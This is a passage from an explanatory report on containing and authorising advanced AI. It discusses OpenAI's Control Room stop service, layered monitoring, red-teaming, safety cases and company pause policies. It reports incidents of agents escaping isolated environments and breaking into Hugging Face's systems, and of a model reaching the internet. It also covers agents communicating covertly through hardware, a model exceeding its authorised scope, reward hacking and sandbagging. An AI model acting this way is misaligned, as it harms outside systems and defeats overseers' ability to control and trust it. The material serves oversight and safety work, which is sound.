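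**Separate credentials.** Credentials are the passwords and digital keys a program presents to show that it may use a service. If each job gets its own key, which opens only what that job needs, credentials limit what an agent can do on machines it can already reach. This works only if people don't leave more powerful keys within the agent's reach. MPost's *OpenAI Unveils Research Infrastructure Architecture For Secure Training Of Advanced AI Models* (2024) described a policy of least privilege at OpenAI in June 2024. The company released secrets only to authorised users and jobs, and required several people to approve access to sensitive resources. Its main concern then was theft of the models. In August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI was still removing shared services that might be vulnerable and reducing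 standing privileges, which are permissions that remain in force when nobody is using them. The earlier policy, though sound, had evidently not been enough to keep permissions from accumulating.

**Protected logs.** Logs limit how long an agent's actions can go unnoticed and let reviewers reconstruct what happened, but they don't prevent those actions by themselves. They are useful only if they record the right events, the agent can't alter them, and somebody reviews them. Two records from different places are better than one, because a connection that appears in the network log but not in the transcript of the agent's actions is a reason to investigate. For sensitive work, OpenAI compares the transcript with network logs and other measurements before deciding whether to alert a person, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report.

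### A stop control outside the agent's reach

In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that can cut off a research job's supply of model output. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code requests an identification number from Control Room. Each time the job needs model output, it sends that number to the inference engine (the software that runs the model), which checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system sends the number to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated. The engine then refuses all further requests from that job. Jobs that involve agents must also have an approved safety case.

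The design follows the rule of external enforcement. OpenAI's research code is spread across many teams and changes often, so the company judged it a poor place for a critical protection. The inference engines have fewer and more uniform code paths, so one check there covers every job. This stated reason has little to do with agents that edit their own code, but it applies to them too, because frequent changes make code a poor place for a safety control whether people or agents make them.

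OpenAI says a model can keep producing output for up to 35 seconds after a stop instruction. The delay comes from a cache, which temporarily stores recent authorisations so that Control Room doesn't have to handle every request afresh. The company wants to eliminate the delay. If Control Room fails, the engines refuse every request until it recovers, so that nobody can escape the control by disabling it. At the time of the announcement, this applied to research on frontier models and was due to extend to other research within days, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

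CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out several limits. The 35 seconds begin only once somebody has decided to stop the job. The research process may continue without model output, so a script the agent started earlier could still be running. OpenAI has published no independent test results, and has not said how often it has used the control or how many of the stops followed false alarms. Control Room also could not stop a model that had replicated onto somebody else's hardware, because it works by refusing requests to OpenAI's inference engines and the copy would send none. The Insider reports that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system. Those checks can reveal a copy inside OpenAI's own clusters, but only the outer barriers can prevent one from leaving.

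### Isolation for a self-copying program

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports research on uncontrolled copying by a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The researchers ran every experiment inside a contained virtual network, with barriers that needed to hold even if the worm took over the machines inside it. The hypervisor enforced the network controls from outside the virtual machines, so a worm with full control of one of them still could not have edited the rules from there. The researchers also used launch attestation, a check at start-up that a machine is running the software its operators approved. Without this check, a mistake in the set-up could leave the experiment running behind the wrong barriers.

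The researchers also restricted who could reach the worm. Only the research team, overseen by its institution, has access to the source code, the agent's configuration and the experimental data. The team told university officials how sensitive the work was so that the officials could help protect the equipment from intruders. The university is setting up a process to vet outside researchers who want access for defensive work. An isolated environment has to prevent theft as well as escape, because a stolen copy would be outside all of its barriers.

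Isolation is easier for such an experiment than for a company, because Guan and colleagues could design a closed network around one program, whereas OpenAI had to add barriers to research clusters already in use. Help Net Security reports that this work caused significant costs and delays, and that in August many jobs involving Astra, then OpenAI's upcoming flagship model, were waiting to move to more secure environments.

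### What OpenAI learned from July and September

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's internal cyber-security evaluations left their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, a model in training reached the live internet from an environment that was supposed to be closed. OpenAI paused some of its training after each event.

The July event exposed gaps in monitoring as well as in the barriers. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were off during the evaluations in which the event began. Afterwards the company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then restored a narrower way to run code, strengthened isolation for untrusted code, tightened network restrictions and assessed each job before letting it resume.

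OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which works in steps so that the most resource-intensive checks apply to the fewest cases. Small classifiers called activation probes check a model's internal activity for worrying patterns. Another model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If the concern remains, an investigating agent examines the whole record, and a person may receive an alert. The probes are set to catch as much as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. Because OpenAI does not yet know how well they detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, it also passes to the next step a random 5% of the activity they did not flag.

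OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert is for a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and should pause the activity if they can't. The company tested the new monitors by running them on a replay of the activity recorded in July. Business Today reports that in the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their environment, and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

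That replay is encouraging, but OpenAI ran it itself, and Diario TI found no published independent validation. OpenAI also expanded the monitoring after learning what the July agents had done, so a good result on the same records is unsurprising. The September event is better evidence because it was new and happened while the monitors were running. They flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

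NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run did not stop automatically as OpenAI had expected, that staff were unsure whether it should have, and that someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. Detection had met the target with time to spare, and the delay came from deciding and acting. Control Room deals with acting. If an alert and its review each took the full 30 minutes, the 35-second stop would take up about 1% of the whole process. Making the stop instant would therefore matter less than ensuring that staff know when to give the instruction, or that a monitor can give it without them.

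The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports the company's estimate that monitoring uses compute equal to "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model to produce output. If a monitored job used 1,000 chips for inference, the monitoring would need about 200 more. The estimate leaves out work that the system doesn't monitor and the computing that updates a model's weights, so it doesn't mean that monitoring takes a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power. Help Net Security adds that the overhead varies between training and evaluation jobs.

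### What a passed test supports

OpenAI looks for weaknesses in its barriers by assigning teams of its strongest models to try to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from, a practice called red-teaming. In a statement of 23 October, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company said these teams found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from OpenAI's monitors. They did find previously unknown weaknesses, including some in virtual machines, and a way for agents to communicate through the hardware. OpenAI used the findings to strengthen its defences and contributed fixes to open-source software.

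The red team may still have found routes that were hard to use or that the monitors would have noticed. Such routes could become usable when a more capable model arrives or when somebody turns the monitors off. A safety case that relies on the test should say that it supports a claim only about these barriers, with this monitoring, against attackers of this ability.

If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 300 failures in a row would happen only about 5% of the time, so 300 failures are fairly good evidence that the chance is below 1%. A chance below 1% may still be too high. At one in a thousand, 10,000 attempts would produce about ten successes. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that later agents will be no better at them. Copies of one model tend to try similar things, so 300 failures may represent far fewer separate ideas. One model's failures, however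 many there are, are also weak evidence about a more capable model, which may succeed by a method that the old one could never have found.

An agent that improves itself becomes a more capable attacker after each successful change, so a test can go out of date even if the barriers stay the same. Ordinary maintenance can also make a test out of date, such as when engineers add a service or change a setting. OpenAI has responded by reserving computing power for continuous red-teaming and by including large-scale red-teaming in the safety cases it uses to decide whether frontier training can proceed. This helps most if the company tests the barriers with its newest model, but that model has to be contained during the test, and the only barriers with a record of success are those that held against weaker models.

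Tests can also miss behaviour that appears only over long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The company saw failures that its existing tests had missed, suspended access, and built new tests from those failures before restoring limited use.

Using AI to test and repair the barriers also makes the rule of external enforcement somewhat harder to keep. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. When a model finds a flaw, engineers can verify it themselves. But a model that writes the settings for its successor's environment helps enforce the limits on AI systems like itself, and a mistake or a hidden aim could pass from one model to the next. People, or checks that the model can't edit, would have to approve those settings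 for enforcement to remain external.

### Whether perfect containment is possible

Some theorists argue that no amount of testing could guarantee containment. In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues based this claim on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. This task is known as the halting problem.

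Alfonseca and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent system, because such a system could in principle run any program, and no checker can always tell correctly whether a given program will harm people. Their proof starts by assuming that such a checker exists. For any program T, one can write a second program that runs a harmless simulation of T and then, if T stops, does something harmful. The second program causes harm exactly when T stops, so the checker's answer about it would also show whether T stops. This would work for every T, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can do that, so the checker cannot exist.

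The proof is sound, but it concerns a checker that must be right about every possible program. A checker can still be right about many programs and reject any it can't verify, though it would reject some harmless ones. Takashita's check of the trading application works roughly this way, since it reports a forbidden path whether or not the program would ever take it.

The proof is also about predicting what a program will do, whereas most of the layers restrict what the program can affect. A network barrier can block all outgoing traffic without anyone predicting which messages a program will send, and Control Room can stop a job without knowing what it would have done next. Time limits weaken the connection with the halting problem further, because anyone can find out whether a program stops within an hour by running it for an hour. The proof gives no probabilities, so an engineer can't use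 it to estimate whether a second barrier makes harm half as likely or a thousand times less likely.

Several of the weaknesses that OpenAI found in 2026 were faults in software and settings that engineers could repair. Engadget reports that the company responded to the hardware channel between agents by adding monitoring checks for models trying to collaborate. All of these weaknesses are closer to Lampson's problem of the unlisted channel than to Turing's theorem. The company's stated aim, which is narrower than perfect containment, is always to be able to prevent a frontier model from gaining unauthorised, arbitrary access to the live internet. Turing's theorem doesn't rule that out, but it becomes relevant when a result is about to leave the isolated environment. Somebody then has to judge whether a new program or model is safe to use elsewhere, and no general test can settle that question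 for every program.

### Why OpenAI does not rely on isolation alone

OpenAI concluded from the July event that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. A barrier can fail in unforeseen ways, and without other safeguards the failure continues until an outsider notices it. Monitoring shortens that time if the monitors can follow what the model is doing. The company therefore tests how readily its monitors can detect misbehaviour from a model's actions and written reasoning. Cheating is easier to catch when the model writes down its intention to cheat.

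Isolation also has to loosen for a model to do useful work. In internal deployment, OpenAI employees can let a model use more of the internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems, according to IT之家, a Chinese technology news site. Few of the barriers around training can then remain unchanged. OpenAI depends more on the model's alignment, controls in the systems it uses and real-time monitoring, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one setting to the next.

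## Thresholds and stages of authorisation

A safety review can be triggered by what a model can do or by what somebody wants to do with it. For example, an engineer who asks for ten times as many chips has to justify the request, however weak the model is. A capability threshold instead requires stronger safeguards once tests show that a model has reached the stated level, even if its developer had planned no change. Reviews can also start after an incident or a set period, as with the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying.

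Developers have to choose thresholds early because the safeguards are slow to build. In April 2025 Clymer and colleagues wrote that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation.

### Two thresholds for automated research

Clymer and colleagues proposed two thresholds. A laboratory reaches Threshold One when AI agents "automate most internal research and engineering". Under their test, this has happened if the laboratory would lose more productivity by not using AI agents in its software research and development than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. For example, a laboratory would meet the threshold if its productivity would fall by 40% without the agents and by 30% with half the staff.

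A laboratory reaches Threshold Two when its agents can "rapidly improve to catastrophic capabilities with little compute and little human assistance". Rapid improvement might take up to a year. Catastrophic capabilities are enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. "Little compute" means less than 100 times the compute leading developers use for training at the time, which is still an enormous amount. "Little human assistance" means no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give.

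Each threshold is a deadline for two recommendations. By Threshold One, developers should:

1. thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how people or agents train their AI systems, test them and establish that they are safe;
2. have robust tools to detect internal agents that egregiously misuse computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs.

By Threshold Two, they should:

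3. rapidly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risks that emerge or grow because of capabilities developed through AI-accelerated research;
4. have enough information security to stop people and AI systems, inside or outside the company, from stealing critical AI software.

These thresholds are not binding in themselves, and only law or the companies' own policies can make them so. Clymer and colleagues call them "communication tools, not triggers for action", and advise developers to strengthen their controls gradually as automation increases.

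### How the companies define dangerous self-improvement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three fields: biology and chemistry, cyber-security, and AI self-improvement. Each has two capability levels, High and Critical. High capability significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Critical capability could create a new kind of threat. Zinner explains that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has one threshold for automated research, which the company can meet in either of two ways.

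| Threshold | What counts as reaching it | What falls due |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls at OpenAI's High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generation of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls at a Critical standard |
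| Anthropic, by replacement | A model could stand in for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost | Closer recording of AI development, security research and systematic alignment assessments |
| Anthropic, by pace | Models make two years' worth of normal progress in one year, and AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain | The same measures |

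A company would meet Anthropic's pace test if progress became twice as fast, but would meet OpenAI's only if it became five times as fast. OpenAI's test has the stricter consequence, since its Critical level calls for a halt, while Anthropic's threshold leads to a programme of further safety work. Anthropic's policy also contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but the company says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

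Anthropic's pace test also requires the company to compare its progress with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. It must also seem likely that progress will accelerate even more if the trend continues. Progress that Anthropic expects counts as well as progress it has observed. According to a document dated 9 November 2026 and published with Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's newest released model, that model had probably not met the threshold. Anthropic could still tell investors the next day that it had met the threshold, because the test includes expected progress.

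Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, quoted by Clymer and colleagues, describes the danger as the misuse of models "capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress", leading to the "unsafe attainment or proliferation" of other powerful models. This description focuses on who obtains a model and what they build with it. OpenAI's Critical level also covers the danger that people lose control of the system itself, which could happen even if nobody stole or misused the model.

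The levels in OpenAI's framework also determine when safeguards are required. For a model at the High level, the company must have security controls during development and safeguards against severe harm before deployment. A model at High in cyber-security also needs safeguards against its own misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. At the Critical level, the company must have safeguards during development, regardless of its release plans.

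Autonomous replication has no such threshold. OpenAI lists it among its "research categories" because it considers its understanding of the threat too immature to set a formal level, and plans to make replication a tracked category later. A model could therefore become able to copy itself and resist shutdown without triggering a halt, unless its abilities in cyber-security, biology or AI research reached the Critical level.

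### Inside one gate

Suppose a team at OpenAI wants 5,000 employees to use a new model for daily engineering work, and the model has reached the High capability threshold in cyber-security. The team's request should define the new use by stating who will use the model, for what work, with which tools and for how long. If the team asks only to "use the model internally", reviewers cannot tell how much evidence is enough.

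The framework puts the evidence into two reports. A Capabilities Report collects the results of automated tests and anything that affects how to read them. A Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches each with safeguards, gives evidence of how well they work and estimates the remaining risk. The team might argue, for example, that the model follows its instructions reliably, that monitoring would catch it if it did not, or that its restricted permissions leave it unable to cause severe harm.

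OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews both reports. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose better ones or narrower conditions. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and a board committee oversees that decision. The group can consult outside experts, but its members work for the company that wants to use the model.

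In this case the group might recommend access for 500 employees instead of 5,000, with monitoring of every session, no access to the monitoring system's code, and human approval for any command that deletes data. Staff should be able to check whether each condition is met, which rules out conditions such as "use with caution".

Permission should also expire, perhaps after 60 days or when the team installs a new version of the model, whichever comes first. Access would then end unless the reviewers renewed it, so an outdated permission would lapse even if nobody noticed a problem. OpenAI's framework has a related rule, which requires a new assessment if the company significantly changes the conditions in which people use a model, for example by letting customers train it further, and the existing reports no longer fit.

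Some events should end permission at once, such as a monitoring failure, a security boundary alert that staff cannot explain, or the discovery of a dangerous ability that the tests missed. The authorisation decision should list these events and name the people who can act on them, so that whoever is on duty doesn't have to work out the policy first.

### From evidence to a safety case

A safety case organises the evidence into an argument that reviewers can challenge. It states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives the evidence for each, along with the conditions under which the argument holds. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the history of safety cases in safety-critical industries and treat each case as specific to a given context. For example, a case for a system's use by 500 employees does not cover its use by a million customers.

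*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) gives an idea of the structure. In debate, two AI systems argue about an answer, and training rewards the one that persuades a judge. The developer has to defend four claims:

- Training has come close to an equilibrium, a state in which neither system could do better by arguing differently.
- Near that equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in no more than a small share of cases.
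- During deployment, as training continues, the error rate does not drift above a stated limit, ε.
- The system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes at an error rate of ε.

The argument also assumes that the training judgements reward correct answers reliably enough. If any of these claims fails, the conclusion no longer follows. Suppose ε is one in 1,000 and the system makes 50,000 decisions a week. The last claim then has to hold for about 50 errors a week, even if they are the worst 50 the system could plausibly make. The claim about drift is especially hard to defend for an agent that edits training code, because its edits change the process that the developer studied. The developer therefore has to reconsider the case after each accepted edit.

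OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems become more complex in unexpected ways at each new level of ability. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. The Indian Express identifies alignment training, containment and monitoring as their three pillars.

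Alignment training aims to avoid rewarding bad behaviour by accident. In reward hacking, a model finds a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task, and training then reinforces the shortcut. OpenAI recommends that both agents and people check training tasks for such shortcuts, and that automated graders penalise models for exploiting them. The graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because the model could learn to write reasoning that scores well, and monitors would lose some of their best evidence. Developers should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this would block further progress.

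To test containment, OpenAI recommends having checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved partway through training, repeatedly attack the barriers. This addresses the problem that barriers have usually been proven only against weaker models. However, a strong checkpoint needs its own safety analysis before it can take part. The tests should include every service the model could contact during training.

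The monitoring guidelines call for storage where nobody can edit a transcript once it is written, live monitors that miss as little as possible, and urgent alerts that reach a person on call and automatically pause the affected run.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a safety case built on them would not support internal deployment or release. They also describe the materials of a safety case more than its argument. A developer would still have to explain why the safeguards, at their measured strength, are enough for a given run, and what result would show that they are not.

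### Five stages for a change to training code

Suppose the slow research agent from the opening example has become faster and now proposes a change to the code that trains its successor. The change is a new rule for choosing the successor's practice tasks, and the agent predicts that training will need 15% less computing power. This example uses invented numbers to show how permission can grow with the evidence.

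| Stage | What is newly allowed | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Written proposal | The agent reads a copy of the training code and writes its edit, but nobody runs it | No engineer can explain the edit, or it alters the logs, the tests or the stop control |
| 2. Small isolated run | The team trains a small model with the edited code on 64 chips for two days | The agent or the model tries to cross a boundary, or the saving disappears when reviewers repeat the run |
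| 3. Larger run | The team trains a larger model on 4,000 chips for three weeks, with a review each week | The model cheats on more than one task in 1,000, or the results fall outside the team's forecast |
| 4. Internal deployment | Fifty engineers use the new model in their work for 30 days | The model bypasses a restriction, or the monitors miss serious misbehaviour that engineers have planted to test them |
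| 5. Release | Customers use the model, starting with a small group | Testers or customers obtain dangerous help that the safeguards should have blocked, or internal alerts reveal a new kind of failure |

Stopping a project at the written proposal stage wastes the least work. Before anyone runs the code, the team should record what it expects, including any effects on safety that it thinks unlikely. Otherwise it can later claim that almost any result was roughly what it expected.

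In the small run, reviewers train one model with the old code and another with the new, keeping everything else the same. They compare the two models for dishonesty and willingness to break rules as well as for cost. A new way of choosing tasks might cut costs by favouring tasks that are easy to cheat on, and reviewers who compared only costs would count this as a success.

Suppose the small run saves 15% and the team forecasts a saving of between 10% and 20% for the larger one. If the larger run saves 40%, it should stop even though the result is better than forecast, because the team evidently does not understand what the edit does. An unexpectedly good result is as strong evidence as an unexpectedly bad one that the small run was a poor guide.

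By the fourth stage there are two things to authorise, the edited code and the model it produced. Permission for the engineers to use the model should not let another team use the code to train something ten times larger. Release then gives access to people the company doesn't know, some of whom will try to misuse the model. The company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall published weights, so publishing them would need a separate decision.

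None of the five stages authorises replacing the agent that proposed the edit with the new model. After such a replacement, a model trained with the agent's code would write the next edit, so the team should make a new request for it, starting with a written proposal. Anthropic's 14-day wait would apply at about this point.

### OpenAI's stages in practice

OpenAI separates the research, internal deployment and external deployment stages with safety reviews. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes some of the evidence used in these reviews. Before internal deployment, OpenAI tests for specific failures, such as evading a security restriction, and replays past coding work to see how the new model behaves. Before external deployment, it runs more tests, arranges outside testing for its most capable models and reviews the alerts from internal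 use.

These stages depend on the number and variety of a model's users, which are a poor guide to how much the model does. According to the same report, OpenAI assembled 10,000 agents to work on one mathematical problem during the research stage, more than most customers would ever run. In the constructed example, both the small and larger runs would fall within research. A company that reviewed a model only when it left research could greatly increase the scale of its experiments without a review.

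Events in the summer of 2026 led OpenAI to add stops within and between these stages. OpenAI first suspended internal access to its long-running model. Before restoring access, it trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions and built a monitor that evaluates whole sequences of actions, since each step can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. The monitor can pause a session and prompt the user to review it.

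OpenAI then replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and several weeks later reported no serious evasion. This process was close to a full gate, because OpenAI revoked access, gathered new evidence, set new conditions and then restored less access than users might have wanted. However, OpenAI itself chose which situations to replay and rated the severity of the misses.

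OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The company also kept its largest planned frontier run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. The hold resembled the gate between the small and larger runs in the example, but the August announcement did not specify what level of evidence would be enough to lift it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR has since agreed to assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

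After the September event, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company used those 11 days to investigate the cause and add blocks in two independent layers. The halt was a response to a failure, not a planned gate.

The clearest example of a refused release is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but withheld it because, according to a Wall Street Journal account reported by Reuters, it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, the company still cited Astra as an example of a model it holds back when the model needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI's approval process was therefore able to stop a valuable product on evidence gathered before release.

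### Anthropic's pauses and its revised policy

Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A training environment is a set of tasks and tools that a model practises with, so a company can stop the risky ones while other training continues. This is less disruptive than a general halt, but it works only if the company can tell which environments are risky.

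In November Anthropic went further and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company also postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the training delay, and that it had freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. He said he would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Staged authorisation is meant to stop work before an incident, as this delay did, but here the company itself judges whether progress is good enough to resume.

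METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies' policies shared commitments to halt development if dangerous abilities arrive before the safeguards against them are ready. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The policy relies instead on published risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals.

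The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for giving up its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei responded by listing sacrifices the company had made, such as delaying its Mythos model and filtering requests related to biological weapons very strictly. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepts that these sacrifices were substantial. They are good evidence of Anthropic's past willingness to make sacrifices, but Calvin's complaint was about whether it is bound to slow down or stop when that requires a greater one.

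The argument for dropping the pledge is that a careful company gains little by stopping alone if less careful ones overtake it. Amodei considers a general halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. OpenAI's framework addresses the same problem more narrowly. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but only if it confirms the facts, judges that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change and keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions limit how far competition can lower the standard, whereas an exemption for any company without a large lead could apply most of the time.

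The Roadmap does make some promises easier to check, because Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives the goals that the company has completed or meaningfully changed. In February, the company set out to build an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological safeguards that would match all the participants in its public reward programme combined. It aimed to finish by 1 January 2027 and, by its own account, finished on 6 October 2026. But a developer can meet every goal on time and still have safeguards too weak for its next model, because completion dates don't measure whether safeguards are sufficient in the way a capability threshold does.

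### Where staged permission fails

Some thresholds depend on comparisons that nobody can make. No laboratory will lay off half its researchers to test whether it has reached Threshold One, and OpenAI cannot rerun 2024 with a new assistant to measure how much it would have helped. Anthropic's pace test is more concrete, but the figures for July 2026 were too close to a doubling to show whether the company had crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed it by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The confidence interval around METR's later estimate also included values above and below two.

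One remedy is for a developer to act when it cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI did this on 7 August, when it decided that Astra might be at the Critical level in cyber-security and extended monitoring to all of the model's tool use. Another is to compare a new model with a known one. OpenAI's August rules required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. Staff can apply such a rule more easily than one based on a hypothetical mid-career engineer.

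OpenAI has since proposed a numerical scale for the whole industry. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, measured partly by perplexity. This is a standard measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

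where p is the probability that the model gave to each word or part of a word that actually came next. If p is always one in eight, perplexity is 8, and if p is always one in four, it is 4. Lower numbers mean better prediction.

Perplexity takes little compute to measure and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a model. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that it has two serious limits, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. Perplexity values from different laboratories are hard to compare, and the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become much better at research while its perplexity stayed the same. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published values, which come from its internal code.

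A second weakness is that companies can rewrite a rule as they approach it. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. The update was still to come on 18 August 2026, 11 days after OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached that level. On 1 September *Path to Astra* named the model as OpenAI's first at Critical in cyber-security, and AFP reported the start of its release two days later. OpenAI had tightened its controls and paused many Astra jobs in the meantime, so it had not ignored the threshold. The 2025 framework had left the Critical standard to be written later, so it is hard to judge from that document whether the controls met it.

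Anthropic may also change its rules again. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company was considering an update to its policy to preserve human control over the development of frontier models. Revision can be justified, since a policy written for weaker models may need stronger protections. A company could publish the old wording beside the new and state what the old rule would have required of its current model, so that outsiders can judge whether the new rule is stronger or just more convenient. It should do so before any permission depends on the change.

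Reviewers can also defer to automated reports. OpenAI's framework relies on automated tests because the company releases models too often for experts to examine each one in depth. If a model scores below the preset levels, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it has not reached a threshold and recommend no further action. This is efficient if the scores are right, but a model that deliberately underperforms on tests (known as sandbagging) would produce the same reassuring report as a weak model. To address this, the framework calls for tests that overcome sandbagging or for a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. As a further safeguard, reviewers can rerun a random sample of the tests and read the raw transcripts before the summary, particularly if an AI system wrote the summary.

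A small run can miss problems that appear in a larger one. If a model attempts 3,000 tasks in the small run without cheating, the true rate could still be about one in 1,000. At that rate, a larger run of ten million tasks would contain 10,000 cases of cheating, and training might reward each one. The rate may also rise as the model gets better at finding shortcuts. OpenAI had a related problem when tests designed for shorter tasks missed the failures of its long-running model. The constructed example therefore includes weekly reviews during the larger run, because a single approval at the start would rest on evidence about a weaker model.

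Separate changes can also have a combined effect that nobody approved. Suppose one team gets permission to shorten a model's written reasoning to save money, and another gets permission to replace some human checks with a monitor that reads this reasoning. Each change passes its own tests, but together they leave the monitor with little to read, and neither team's safety case covers the problem. Safety engineers use systems thinking to look for accidents like this, which arise from interactions between parts that work properly on their own. At a gate, this would mean keeping a single list of all permissions in force and checking, before granting another, which existing safety cases depend on what it would change.

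## Approving an agent's changes to itself and its copies

An agent that edits its own tools can produce new versions much faster than a company can put them through the kind of approval gate it uses for a training run. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrote its own code and produced 80 new versions in about two weeks. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) presents an agent that works on open research problems and can also edit its own prompts and tools. Both systems automate much of the approval process, and their results show where automation works and where a person is still needed.

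The Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2007, would change itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice, so their Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on coding tasks instead. Approval then depends on how well the changed agent performs on a sample of tasks, and on whether the agent can influence the scoring.

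### One change, from proposal to use

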